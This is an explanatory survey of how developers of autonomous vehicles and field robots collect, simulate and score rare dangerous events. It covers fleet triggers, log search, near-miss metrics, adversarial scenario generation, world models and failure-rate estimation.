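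More randomisation can also make a policy worse. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, say that excessive randomisation makes policies overcautious, and that developers have largely abandoned it in favour of measuring the robot more precisely. This is a position paper, written partly by employees of a humanoid robot company, and it offers no new measurements on the point. The practice clearly persists, since the study of lunar soil recommends its ground model partly because the model is easy to randomise. Developers who do switch to a single, carefully measured model could improve ordinary performance while giving the policy less practice with unusual conditions.

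More varied data doesn't automatically produce a better simulator, either. Singh trained another set of learned simulators on up to 6 million moments of motion, many of them from failing policies, random movements and altered physics. The most accurate of these predicted the robot's motion better than the published model up to 100 steps ahead. Yet a policy that walked reliably in the physics simulator fell in 39% of episodes in the learned one. Singh attributes part of this to design mistakes, including too little training, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained version could do.

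Even varied training can leave a robot unprepared for conditions that its data lacks or barely covers. In *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025), a forest robot struggled with plants that were common at the test site but absent from its training data. A version trained on data from a similar site handled them better but was less robust overall because it had less data. A third version got stuck among thin stems, which its training data barely included.

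General skills seem most likely to help when a new condition affects the machine in a way it has already practised. They help much less when the machine lacks the information it needs. For example, a car that handles slippery roads very well still can't see how deep floodwater is, and by the time it senses the current, it may be too late to stop.

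## How are rare events collected from the real world?

To improve how a car handles floodwater, a developer needs recordings of cars encountering it, but a fleet records far too much for people to review it all. A taxi with eight cameras, each taking ten half-megabyte pictures a second, would produce 144 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, if all 3,791 taxis in Waymo's flood recall drove ten hours a day, they would produce about 5.5 million gigabytes daily, not including lidar and radar data. Developers therefore save selected moments, search what they have saved, and ask people to check the results.

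### Triggers on the machine

A trigger is a rule that runs on the machine and determines which moments to save. The machine continuously overwrites a short recording of the recent past. When the trigger fires, the machine stores that recording and the seconds that follow.

The simplest triggers flag a recording when the machine brakes hard or a human operator takes over. They need almost no computing, but they are imprecise. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) finds that hard-braking triggers flag an entire scene because of one brief event, so someone still has to search the scene for the relevant moment.

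Other triggers compare the outputs of different models. If a camera detector finds a pedestrian where a lidar detector finds nothing, at least one of them is wrong, and the machine can save the data without knowing which. Developers can also run new software in the background while the current version drives, and save the data from moments when the two would act differently.

A surprise trigger compares what other road users do with what the machine predicted. Surprise is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the machine gave to what happened. A car that takes one of two equally likely exits has a surprise of 1 bit, while one that makes a U-turn the machine considered a one-in-a-thousand possibility has a surprise of about 10 bits. But *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that unusual events are not always dangerous.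 A surprise trigger can respond to a harmless procession of vintage tractors and miss tailgating on a freeway, which is dangerous but hardly surprising.

### Searching stored logs

Developers have to choose a trigger before the event they want it to record. After the San Antonio flood, an engineer might want every earlier drive through standing water, even though no trigger had been set to save those drives. A search can still find them if the fleet kept the logs for some other reason.

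Engineers used to write a rule for each search by hand, but according to *SMc2f* (2026) the field is moving quickly to searches in plain language. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested several methods on 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 short driving logs. In the best of its own methods, a language model turns the description into a small program built from ready-made functions such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program runs on the recorded tracks of nearby vehicles and people.

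The methods were compared on balanced accuracy, which averages how often a search accepts logs that contain the event and how often it rejects logs that don't. Guessing scores 50%. The program method scored 72%. A similarity method, which converts the description and pictures of each object into lists of numbers and compares them, scored 51%. It processed each object cropped from its surroundings, one moment at a time, so it could not recognise an interaction between two vehicles.

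The program method fails when its functions cannot express the request, as with rain or darkness. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added functions that query a vision-language model about the weather, road surface or traffic lights. These functions and more robust motion functions raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 77% on the paper's validation logs. The top six teams in that year's competition scored between 73% and 81%.

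These scores would look worse on a real fleet's logs. In RefAV, four-fifths of the log-description pairs are true matches. Suppose instead that one log in 1,000 contains the event, and that a search correctly classifies 80% of the logs with the event and 80% of those without it. From 100,000 logs, it would return 80 of the 100 that contain the event, along with 19,980 that don't.

### From a saved moment to a test case

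*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo turns a stored drive into a test. Suppose a taxi swerves around a sofa that has fallen off a pickup. Software first labels the objects in the log, and a rule for dangerous debris in the taxi's path selects the clip. A person then checks whether the situation is unusual enough to keep. In Waymo's case study, reviewers kept about 30% of the clips they checked.

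Human raters then watch the whole clip and mark the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the sofa is plainly visible and the taxi has begun to respond. They also write why they chose that frame. A motion model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12, and the raters choose three.

Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Steering smoothly around the sofa might earn 10, while stopping too sharply might earn 9. Driving into it after reacting late would earn 6 at most, because raters can deduct more when faults combine.

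The result is a test for other planners. A planner receives the camera images and the taxi's past motion, and proposes its own path. If it stays close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's rating. Otherwise the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1), for e greater than 1

Here e is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed, either sideways or lengthwise, whichever ratio is larger. At 11 metres per second or faster, the allowance five seconds ahead is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. A plan that is 2.25 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has an e of 1.25 and scores 5.6. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never goes below 4.

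Engineers can also alter the logged event, for example by moving the sofa, to make variants for simulation.

### Scoring near misses

Developers also collect near misses, and they need a measure of how near each one was. The most common is time to collision, which Li and colleagues trace to Hayward in 1972. For one vehicle following another, it is

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the car has slowed to 18 metres per second by the time the gap is 12 metres, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. A fleet might save every moment when it falls below some threshold, such as 2 seconds.

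The time-to-collision formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. If two cars follow one another at 30 metres per second, 5 metres apart, the gap is not closing, so their time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the rear driver takes a second to brake equally hard, the cars collide about 1.3 seconds after the front car starts braking. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure intended for car-following risks that the formula misses.

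Time to collision also ignores how hard it would be to escape. A car closing at 10 metres per second from 10 metres away and one closing at 2 from 2 metres away both have one second left. To avoid hitting a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, a car must brake at

required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

which is 5 metres per second squared for the faster car, a hard stop, and only 1 for the slower.

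For paths that cross, engineers often use post-encroachment time, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the next arriving. If a cyclist leaves the zone and a car enters it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even if neither braked.

None of these measures includes the harm a collision would do. *RiskNet* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds the energy of the potential impact, which depends on the two masses and their relative speed. By energy alone, a 1,500 kg car approaching an 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second would count for about a tenth as much as the same car approaching another 1,500 kg car at that speed. The formula has a separate weight for the type of road user, and the ranking of pedestrian near misses will depend heavily on that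 weight's value.

### Missed events and false alarms

Developers can train a model to predict how likely a situation is to end badly, instead of choosing a formula. They then have to decide how high the predicted risk must be to flag a situation. Lowering this threshold catches more dangerous moments but raises more false alarms.

In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce both kinds of error in stages. A simple model discards obviously safe moments, and a more complex one sorts the rest. Reinforcement learning on episodes that ended badly then refines the complex model's predictions. They tested the method on two toy simulations, a moon lander and a two-legged walker. For the lander, it found 99.18% of critical moments and correctly dismissed 99.06% of ordinary ones.

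The method is very accurate on the lander, but it still raises about 118 false alarms per critical moment because the training data contained 12,600 ordinary moments for every critical one. For the walker, which had about 15,600 ordinary moments per critical one and lower accuracy, it raises about 1,300. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to reject a false alarm, finding one critical moment takes about 40 minutes for the lander and seven hours for the walker. A company might accept that when searching stored logs, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would be useless.

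Li and colleagues' newer method avoids asking for an exact probability. It learns from pairs of moments in which one is clearly more dangerous, such as two moments from the same crash, half a second and five seconds before the impact. The model gives each moment a score R and learns to satisfy

probability that A is more dangerous than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If one clip scores two points higher than another, it has an 88% chance of being the more dangerous of the two. In tests on 100-Car and SHRP2, two large studies of ordinary people's driving, Li and colleagues report that their method gave earlier and more precise warnings than formulas such as time to collision. This ranking is enough to decide which clips people should review first, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

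### Crash records, roadside cameras and drones

A fleet's logs contain only the events its own machines encountered. Police records cover all road users, but in little detail. Liu and colleagues counted fatal US crashes by type of road and found the most, 4,924, on undivided two-lane roads. A count like this doesn't show how the vehicles moved in the last five seconds before a crash. Insurance claims can add crashes that nobody reported to the police, but they also contain little information about motion.

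Written crash reports can still provide useful descriptions of rare events. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) turns them into structured cases and generates similar descriptions of ordinary drives from a public data set, so that software can compare the two.

Roadside cameras record motion directly. A camera above a junction can measure near misses among all passing vehicles and pedestrians, even when no fleet vehicle is present, but it covers only that junction. A drone has a better view because vehicles seen from above rarely hide one another. The highD, inD and rounD data sets, which Liu and colleagues used, contain drone recordings of motorways, intersections and roundabouts. However, drones seldom film in storms or at night, so they provide little data on the conditions in which sensors perform worst.

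### Staged trials

When waiting for an event would be too slow or too dangerous, testers can stage it on a closed course, using a dummy that moves out from behind a van, a tyre in the lane, or sprinklers for rain. They know exactly what was in the scene and can repeat the run. The Danish mower tests with dead hedgehogs and Amazon's test with a cart in the delivery area were staged trials.

Researchers rely on staged events to collect rare-event data for farm machinery because a tractor may work for years without meeting a person lying in the grass. *FieldSAFE*, a data set that Kragh and colleagues published in 2017, contains about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing a Danish grass field. The obstacles include people, rocks and barrels, as well as mannequins placed there for the recording. However, two hours in one field cover few crops or kinds of weather.

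Showing a failure rate below 1% on a test track takes about 300 repeated runs without a failure. At five minutes each, they would take 25 hours, and the result would apply to only one dummy, one speed and one kind of light. Sprinklers wet only a short stretch of track, and tests that use them usually lack the darkness and vehicle spray of a real storm.

### Data sets of rare cases

Waymo's public dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each in 11 categories, such as construction, cut-ins and debris. Examples on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. Xu and colleagues applied the selection rules to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The rules selected 6,888 miles, and human review reduced these to about 0.03% of all the miles driven.

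That is one mile in about 3,100, or about 16 miles a year for a taxi that drives 50,000. Many of the clips are therefore uncommon rather than extremely rare, and the selection rules also allow freeway merges and overtaking on narrow roads. To support their claim of rarity, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each scene from 0 to 100. Their set scored higher than the others they compared, but the score is the model's rating of how unusual a scene is, not a measure of how often it occurs.

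Scores on the set have improved slowly. The best system that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986 on the 4-to-10 scale. Just over a year later, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110, the highest score in its comparison. Its planner first sketches several possible paths, then examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross.

An average of 8.11 can hide serious failures. A planner could reach it with the lowest possible score on one clip in ten and an average of about 8.6 on the rest. The test also judges only a single five-second plan, not what happens after the car starts to follow it. It still seems better than the usual alternative, which is to measure the distance from the path that the recorded car took. In the supplement *WOD-E2E* (2026), the path that raters scored highest was also the best in a simulation with reacting traffic in 82% of cases,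 compared with 51% for the path chosen by distance.

Other data sets test only whether a detector notices strange objects. CODA contains 1,500 road scenes, selected because they include objects that are unusual in ordinary driving data. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors found few of these objects, with an average recall of 12.8%. Average recall is roughly the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a correct outline. The result dates from 2022, and newer detectors trained on more varied images would probably do better.

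Recordings of a situation don't guarantee that a machine will handle it. In October 2025, Waymo's published selection rules already included flooded roads, construction closures and uniformed people directing traffic, and all three were subjects of its recalls in 2026.

### Failures that trigger nothing

A machine that has high confidence in a wrong decision may show no sign of trouble. A hard-braking trigger would have missed the taxi that only slowed for the San Antonio flood, and perhaps also the one that slowed before illegally passing a school bus. Waymo's monitoring caught the school-bus case, so the company evidently uses more than braking to detect such events. But a stopped school bus matches none of the specific rules for Waymo's public data set, so it would be included only if it also fitted a broader category or someone searched for it.

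Developers can estimate how many events their triggers miss by comparing two of them. Suppose hard braking catches 60 real near misses in a month, disagreement between models catches 50, and 30 appear in both groups. Disagreement therefore caught half of the events that braking caught. If it catches half of all events, there were 100, and both triggers missed 20. The number missed is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the triggers are independent, and both can miss a mistake when the machine moves smoothly and its models are confident. Reviewing randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving would find some of the missed events, but slowly.

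### Lost frequencies

A collection of events also doesn't show how often each kind happens. If a company has 1,000 clips of debris and ten of floods, debris may be a hundred times as common, or the company's rule for saving debris clips may be looser. Waymo averages scores on its public set over the 11 types of scenario, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. This stops the common types from dominating, but the average can't be used to estimate risk per mile.

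A developer can preserve information about how often rare events occur by recording how many miles of driving data each selection rule was applied to and what share of the resulting clips reviewers kept, as Xu and colleagues did in their case study. Statistical weights can then correct for the selection, except for events that no rule could have selected.

### Why companies seldom share

Pooling recordings across companies would help most with the rarest events. If ten companies of equal size each met a situation once in five years, together they would meet it twice a year. But companies publish little beyond what regulators require. Even the most complete public data on crashes involving driverless vehicles lack the exact time, the speed at impact and the detailed motion of the vehicles, according to Sandhaus and colleagues.

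In one interview study, 12 employees who work with crash and near-miss data at driverless-vehicle companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and said the data could reveal how a company's models and tools work. Preparing the data takes so much effort that sharing it can cause disputes even between teams in the same company. Twelve interviews are too few to show how widespread these views are, but they suggest that better sharing software alone won't get companies to share their data.

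Sandhaus and colleagues propose a shared virtual platform of crash-prone road scenarios, which would let companies share dangerous situations without exposing the models that handled them. For example, a company whose taxi encountered a sofa on the road could describe the sofa, the road and the traffic while keeping the taxi's sensor recordings and decisions private. Another company could use this description to test its vehicles' planning, but not whether they would have recognised the sofa from camera images.

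## How are rare events created in simulation?

An engineer can build a simple simulated event from just a written description of the sofa, the road and the traffic, then change the numbers in the description to create thousands of tests. Developers can also alter a recorded event, rebuild a real street and put new objects in it, train a simulated driver to cause crashes, or have a neural network generate the whole scene. The more of an event the computer invents, the wider the range of events developers can test, but the harder it is to know whether the event could happen and whether real sensors would register it in the same way.

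### Varying a written scenario

Suppose an engineer writes a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The engineer can vary five numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them when she steps out, the length of the van and the brightness of the daylight. Ten values for each give 100,000 versions. At 20 seconds a run, a single simulator running in real time would need 23 days to run them all.

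Most of those runs would reveal little. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, almost any policy will stop in time, and if she steps out 5 metres ahead, none will. Engineers therefore learn most from versions near the border between stopping in time and hitting her.

A scripted scenario contains only what its author thought of. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios built from traffic rules and expert knowledge as easy to control but dependent on people choosing by hand which cases to cover. The range for each parameter also comes from someone's judgement, and drawing each value separately can produce unlikely people, such as a toddler who runs like an adult.

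Farm simulators vary whole landscapes in this way. In *AgriGen*, Bajpai, Tleiji and colleagues (2026) present software that generates row crops, orchards and vineyards in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and randomises them for training. They developed it because access to fields is limited and crops grow only in season. With such software, a developer could test a robot among July vines in January. To create a rare event, the developer would still have to put a child or a fawn in the row and decide how much of the child or animal the leaves hide.

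### Altering a recorded event

A recorded near miss gives an engineer a more realistic starting point. In the earlier example of post-encroachment time, a car entered a crossing zone 0.8 seconds after a cyclist left it. Delaying the cyclist by one second puts both in the zone at once. The street, the speeds and the shape of the cyclist's path remain as the sensors recorded them.

The other road users then have to react to the change. If the test car brakes for the delayed cyclist, a van behind it that only replays the recording will run into it. Engineers therefore replace the van's recorded motion with a model of a driver. If that model always brakes in time, the simulation will leave out crashes in which the test car is hit from behind, which account for nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record.

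Models that learn from real traffic react more naturally, but they rarely do anything dangerous because dangerous behaviour is rare in that traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) tries to add danger while keeping the realism. It starts with a model that predicts each road user's next small movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. It then resamples from those predictions, favouring movements that threaten the test car but still leave it a way to escape.

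Small changes to a recording are easier to justify as realistic than large ones. A cyclist who sets off a second later is plausible, but one whose path shifts by three metres may ride through a parked car. Changing the cyclist's path doesn't change the recorded camera images, so this method alone tests prediction and planning but not perception.

### Rebuilding a real street

To test perception too, a simulator must produce images from places where the recording car never was. One method is Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. Software draws the blobs as each recorded camera would have seen them, compares the results with the photographs and adjusts the blobs to reduce the differences. It can then draw the street from a new position. An engineer can also remove a parked van or add a sofa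 to the scene.

NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, AlpaSim, uses reconstructions of this kind. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim's central program passes messages between separate services. The driving policy chooses a path, the physics and traffic services advance the simulation, and the NuRec renderer draws the next camera images from the splats and returns them to the policy. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior*, a marketing page, puts the number of available scenes at roughly 900.

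The images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. If the cameras didn't record the far side of a parked van, for example, the software has to fill it in, and the result may be blurred, missing or surrounded by floating fragments. This is a problem when simulating rare events, because an emergency swerve takes the car off the recorded path. Moving pedestrians are also difficult to simulate.

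Nvidia's scoring counts a collision only while the car is within 4 metres of where the recorded car was, so bad images farther away don't cause false failures. But if a car swerves 5 metres to miss a sofa and hits a tree, the crash doesn't count.

Inserted objects also need care. *Hybrid Analytical-Learned Representations for Preserving Machine-Readable Patterns in Gaussian Splatting* (2025) builds robots' printed navigation markers directly out of splats, and reports that software recognises them better than markers made by ordinary fitting. It demonstrates the method on a simulated farm, where dense plants make scenes visually confusing.

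### Training an adversary to cause failures

An engineer who alters events by hand has to guess where the car will fail. An adversarial search automates the guessing by training another road user to cause a crash. Take a cut-in, with the test car travelling at 20 metres per second and a slower car in the next lane at 10. The search has four steps:

1. The engineer keeps the test car's policy fixed and gives a second policy control of the slower car, the adversary.
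2. The simulator runs the encounter and scores the adversary, with the highest score for a collision and a lower one for coming close.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until the adversary causes crashes reliably.

The adversary soon finds an easy way to win. It moves in 5 metres ahead of the test car and brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap that the test car needs is the difference between their stopping distances:

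gap needed = 20² ÷ (2 × 8) − 10² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 − 6.25 = 18.75 metres

With a gap of only 5 metres, the test car can't avoid the collision by braking, even if it reacts instantly. It can't swerve clear either, because the cars meet after half a second, and in that time a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared moves the car only about 0.6 metres. No policy could have avoided the crash, so it provides no information about the software. But the adversary still gets the highest score for it, so the scoring doesn't favour subtler scenarios.

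A plausibility limit rules out such encounters. Suppose the test car takes half a second to start braking. It travels another 10 metres in that time, so it needs a gap of 28.75 metres to avoid a crash. If it can only brake, it will crash at any gap between 18.75 and 28.75 metres. These failures are useful because a faster-reacting car would avoid them.

Ruan and colleagues designed their search to stay in this band. At every moment, it uses braking distances and sideways room to calculate whether the test car can still escape, while a neural network learns to predict how close the car is to crashing. As long as an escape exists, training pushes the adversary to increase the danger. If the escape is gone, or will be gone at the next step, training pushes it to restore the escape.

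Their distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, with the reaction time removed. This lets the adversary get slightly too close. If the best available hardware needs 0.2 seconds to react, a cut-in at 20 metres counts as avoidable even though no real car could avoid it by braking.

Limiting a search to physically possible events doesn't ensure that the events it finds are likely. A driver can cut in 25 metres ahead on an empty motorway and stop dead, but hardly anyone does. Calculating a failure rate from the failures a search finds therefore requires a separate estimate of how often people behave like that.

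*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a plausibility limit changes crash rates. At simulated junctions, one driving policy crashed in 76.7% of tests against an earlier adversarial method and in 37.5% against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, both without a limit. Adding a limit to the second adversary cut the rate to 5.0%. Many of the crashes without the limit were probably unavoidable, though the limit also makes the adversary gentler in general. The limit was imperfect because the software learned from a small set of drives which situations the car could escape. The adversaries also tended to break traffic rules.

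Without a limit on the adversary, the crash rate depended heavily on which policy it had been trained against. A second driving policy crashed in 61% of tests against an adversary trained against the first policy, but in 45% when the adversary had been trained against the second policy. With the limit, the figures were 10% and 9%. The limited adversary is probably better for comparing two versions of the software, because its results depend less on which policy it was trained against.

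A high crash rate can also result from testing a car that drives poorly. Ruan and colleagues report that their scenarios caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, averaged over three simple driving policies. Those policies observed only the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning and whether a vehicle was in front. In a separate set of left turns, three systems with fuller information crashed in 11% to 16% of runs, although a rule-based driver crashed in 77%.

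### Generating a scene from text or with a world model

Developers can also describe an event in ordinary language. *ChatScene* (2024) turns descriptions of dangerous situations into code in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, and a conventional simulator runs the code. Using text makes it easier to produce many kinds of event, but the test car may not have a fair chance of avoiding a crash. Ruan and colleagues compared the moments before each crash, excluding the last 0.8 seconds, and found that the crash was already unavoidable more often in ChatScene's scenarios than in their own.

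A generative world model produces the sensor readings itself. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar readings, and engineers control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of the road and its users, and written instructions. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo taxi's sensors would have recorded.

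The model can depict things no Waymo taxi has recorded, such as a tornado on the road ahead. It also generates a convincing-looking elephant, but Waymo presumably has no lidar recording of a real elephant to compare it with.

One example Waymo published in February 2026 shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, the taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. Generated images of a flood can test whether the software recognises water and decides to stop. Predicting whether a car that drives on will float away requires more than images, and Waymo doesn't explain whether or how it simulates that.

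Nvidia's world model, OmniDreams, can replace the splat renderer in AlpaSim. Its developers trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving. It starts from one image, a text description of the weather and light, and a map that shows each road user as a box. AlpaSim updates the map after each action, and the model generates the next images from the updated map and the previous images.

The model generates images in blocks. In the tests with several cameras, each block lasted 533 milliseconds, and the car had to commit to a path for the whole block. At 20 metres per second, the car travels almost 11 metres before it can respond to anything new. That may not matter for ordinary lane-keeping, but in the cut-in it is more than half of the 18.75-metre gap.

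Unusual objects can also cause errors in the video. If an engineer paints a deer into the first image but doesn't add a box to the map, the two inputs conflict, and the deer may distort as the video continues. Nvidia's researchers trained another version with some of the boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to keep an object moving plausibly without one. But the model then controls where the deer goes, so the engineer has less control over the test.

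World models' training data also contains little dangerous driving. *ReSim* (2025) describes collecting varied hazardous manoeuvres on real roads as infeasible, and draws on several kinds of data to compensate. Without examples of dangerous driving, a world model might generate a safe-looking outcome for a reckless action, much as Singh's learned simulators rarely predicted a fall.

### How developers measure realism

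The most common measure of generated video is the Fréchet video distance. A neural network converts each clip into a list of numbers that describes its appearance and motion. The distance compares the average and spread of these lists for real and generated clips, and a lower figure means the two sets are more alike. OmniDreams scored 24.8 on 1,000 clips. In a separate test of 20-second videos, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so the video became less realistic as the simulation continued.

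Nvidia used the same measure to compare its two renderers. Near the recorded path, they performed about equally well. Further away, the splat reconstruction deteriorated rapidly, while OmniDreams stayed much more stable. This is good evidence that a world model produces more natural-looking video during a swerve. But the world model also has to invent what was behind the parked van, and it can be wrong about that even when the video looks natural.

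Because this score is an average, rare errors may barely affect it. Nvidia deliberately included extra snow, construction zones and accident scenes in its test clips, but a model that drew every traffic cone badly could still score well.

Another check is to run existing detectors on the generated images and see whether they find cars and lane lines in the positions marked on the map. OmniDreams scored 0.400 for cars and 0.828 for lane lines, on scales where 1 is perfect. Nvidia compares these scores with earlier versions' scores but not with the detectors' scores on the original recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the generated images.

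The most relevant check is whether a driving policy behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. Nvidia ran four policies through 501 scenes and found that they ranked in the same order in OmniDreams and NuRec by their total rate of collisions and road departures. This result seems too weak to support the paper's claim that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, because NuRec is itself a simulator. Three of the four policies were also the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict.

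How good a video looks may be a poor guide to how useful it is. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) includes *World-in-World*, a test of world models which found that visual quality was not the same as task success. *WorldArena* (2026) trained a robot policy on data from several world models. Data from only two of them worked better than real data, and on only one of the two tasks.

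Nvidia's software is open, so outsiders can check it. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in neural reconstructions. Waymo gives no measurement of its model's realism, and no independent test of the model seems to be public.

### Does training on invented events help on real roads?

The largest reported gains come from tests in simulation. Ruan and colleagues continued training one of their simple driving policies on the scenarios their search had found. Its collision rate on routes it had not trained on fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a planner trained against an adversarial world model improved in seven of eight kinds of rare scenario, with ten tests of each. Neither result shows a gain on real roads, because a policy can improve in a simulator by learning how that simulator's adversaries behave.

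In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to create 47,553 training examples. These included 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as jaywalking pedestrians and sudden cut-ins, as well as extra driving at night, in rain and through turns. The researchers trained a policy on the simulated examples together with 28,130 real ones from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They then tested it on real recordings and compared it with the same model trained on the real examples alone.

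The model uses camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Path error is the average distance between this prediction and the path the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of predicted paths that would hit something in the recording.

| Training data | Path error, easy scenes | Path error, hard scenes | Collision rate, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.61 m | 1.29 m | 1.77% |
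| Real and ordinary simulated driving | 0.52 m | 1.07 m | 1.74% |
| Real and simulated hard cases | 0.55 m | 0.67 m | 0.96% |

Adding the simulated hard cases almost halved both the path error and the collision rate in hard scenes. Adding ordinary simulated driving reduced the path error somewhat but left the collision rate almost unchanged, so the improvement depended partly on the kind of driving simulated.

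However, the "hard scenes" in this test are night, rain and turns, not the 13 kinds of dangerous event. For those events, Xiao and colleagues show pictures of individual cases from real recordings but don't report a score. Night driving makes up 12% of the real training examples and 41% of the simulated ones, and turns make up 11% and 54%. The model could have improved simply because it saw more darkness and more turns. The study is therefore good evidence that simulation can fill gaps in a dataset, but weak evidence about long-tail events.

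The test was also not closed-loop, so the model never had to recover from its own mistakes. On the same recordings, an earlier planner that used only the car's own motion, without cameras, predicted paths about as well as some camera-based systems that also received the car's motion. Xiao and colleagues left the motion data out of the hard-scene comparison, so the models couldn't rely on it. However, a path close to the human driver's still isn't necessarily safe.

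When Xiao and colleagues used the same simulated data to train VAD, an established driving network, its path error in hard scenes fell only from 0.88 to 0.87 metres. They attribute this to the difference between simulated and real images. Their own model receives a sentence identifying each example as real or simulated, along with data on each camera's exact position and optics. These inputs help it separate facts about driving from quirks of the data.

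Those additions account for much of the model's accuracy. Over all scenes, the basic model had a path error of 1.03 metres when trained on real data alone. The additions reduced the error to 0.72 metres, and training on simulated data as well reduced it to 0.56 metres. The simulated data was most valuable when real data was scarce. The model had an error of 0.67 metres when trained on a quarter of the real examples and all the simulated ones, slightly less than the 0.72 metres with all the real examples and no simulated ones.

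Other real-data tests show small gains. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving out of 100, the simulated hard cases raised the model's score from 84.6 to 85.6. *Drive&Gen* (2025) trained a planner on generated video and tested it on real driving. The planner's average path error over five seconds fell from 0.7548 to 0.7333, or about 3%. The paper also reports improvements in rain and at night.

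Too much training against adversaries can make ordinary driving worse, which is why Ruan and colleagues avoid the most extreme cases. Developers therefore need to test performance in ordinary driving as well as in rare events.

A more direct test would use real recordings of the same rare event. For example, a developer could train one version of a policy on simulated lane closures and another on the same amount of ordinary simulated driving, then compare them on real closures recorded by the fleet. The small number of recordings would still limit what the comparison could show. With 100 recorded closures, a drop from ten failures to five could easily be due to chance.

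## How is a failure probability computed from simulated rare events?

A developer who has found 1,000 simulated crashes doesn't know how often the car will crash on the road, because an adversarial search may have found all of them in situations that hardly ever arise. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues consider it trivial to show that a car can fail in city traffic, and more important to learn how often it fails and which kinds of failure are most likely.

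### What the calculation estimates

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define the quantity to estimate as

p = probability, under ordinary traffic, that f(X) ≤ γ

Here X is everything that varies from one simulated run to the next, such as where the other vehicles start and how their drivers behave. Researchers model ordinary traffic as a probability distribution over X, fitted to recordings of real drivers. The function f gives each run a safety score, and a run counts as dangerous if its score is at or below the threshold γ. O'Kelly and colleagues use the shortest time to collision during the run as the score. If γ is 0.2 seconds, p is the chance that the car comes within 0.2 seconds of a collision in an ordinary run.

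This definition doesn't assign blame, so a run in which another driver rams the car also counts. The choice of score affects which events look dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave sideswipes lower scores than front or rear collisions. As a result, many of the most dangerous events they found were sideswipes.

### The cost of plain random testing

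The simplest method is to draw runs from ordinary traffic and count the failures. In N runs, the expected number of failures is N × p, and chance typically moves the count up or down by the square root of that number. For a small p this gives

relative error ≈ √(1 ÷ (N × p)), so N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × relative error²)

If the failure probability p is one in a million and the developer wants a relative error of 10%, the required number of runs N is 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. About 100 of those runs would end in failure, and the 95% margin would be about 20% of the estimate in either direction.

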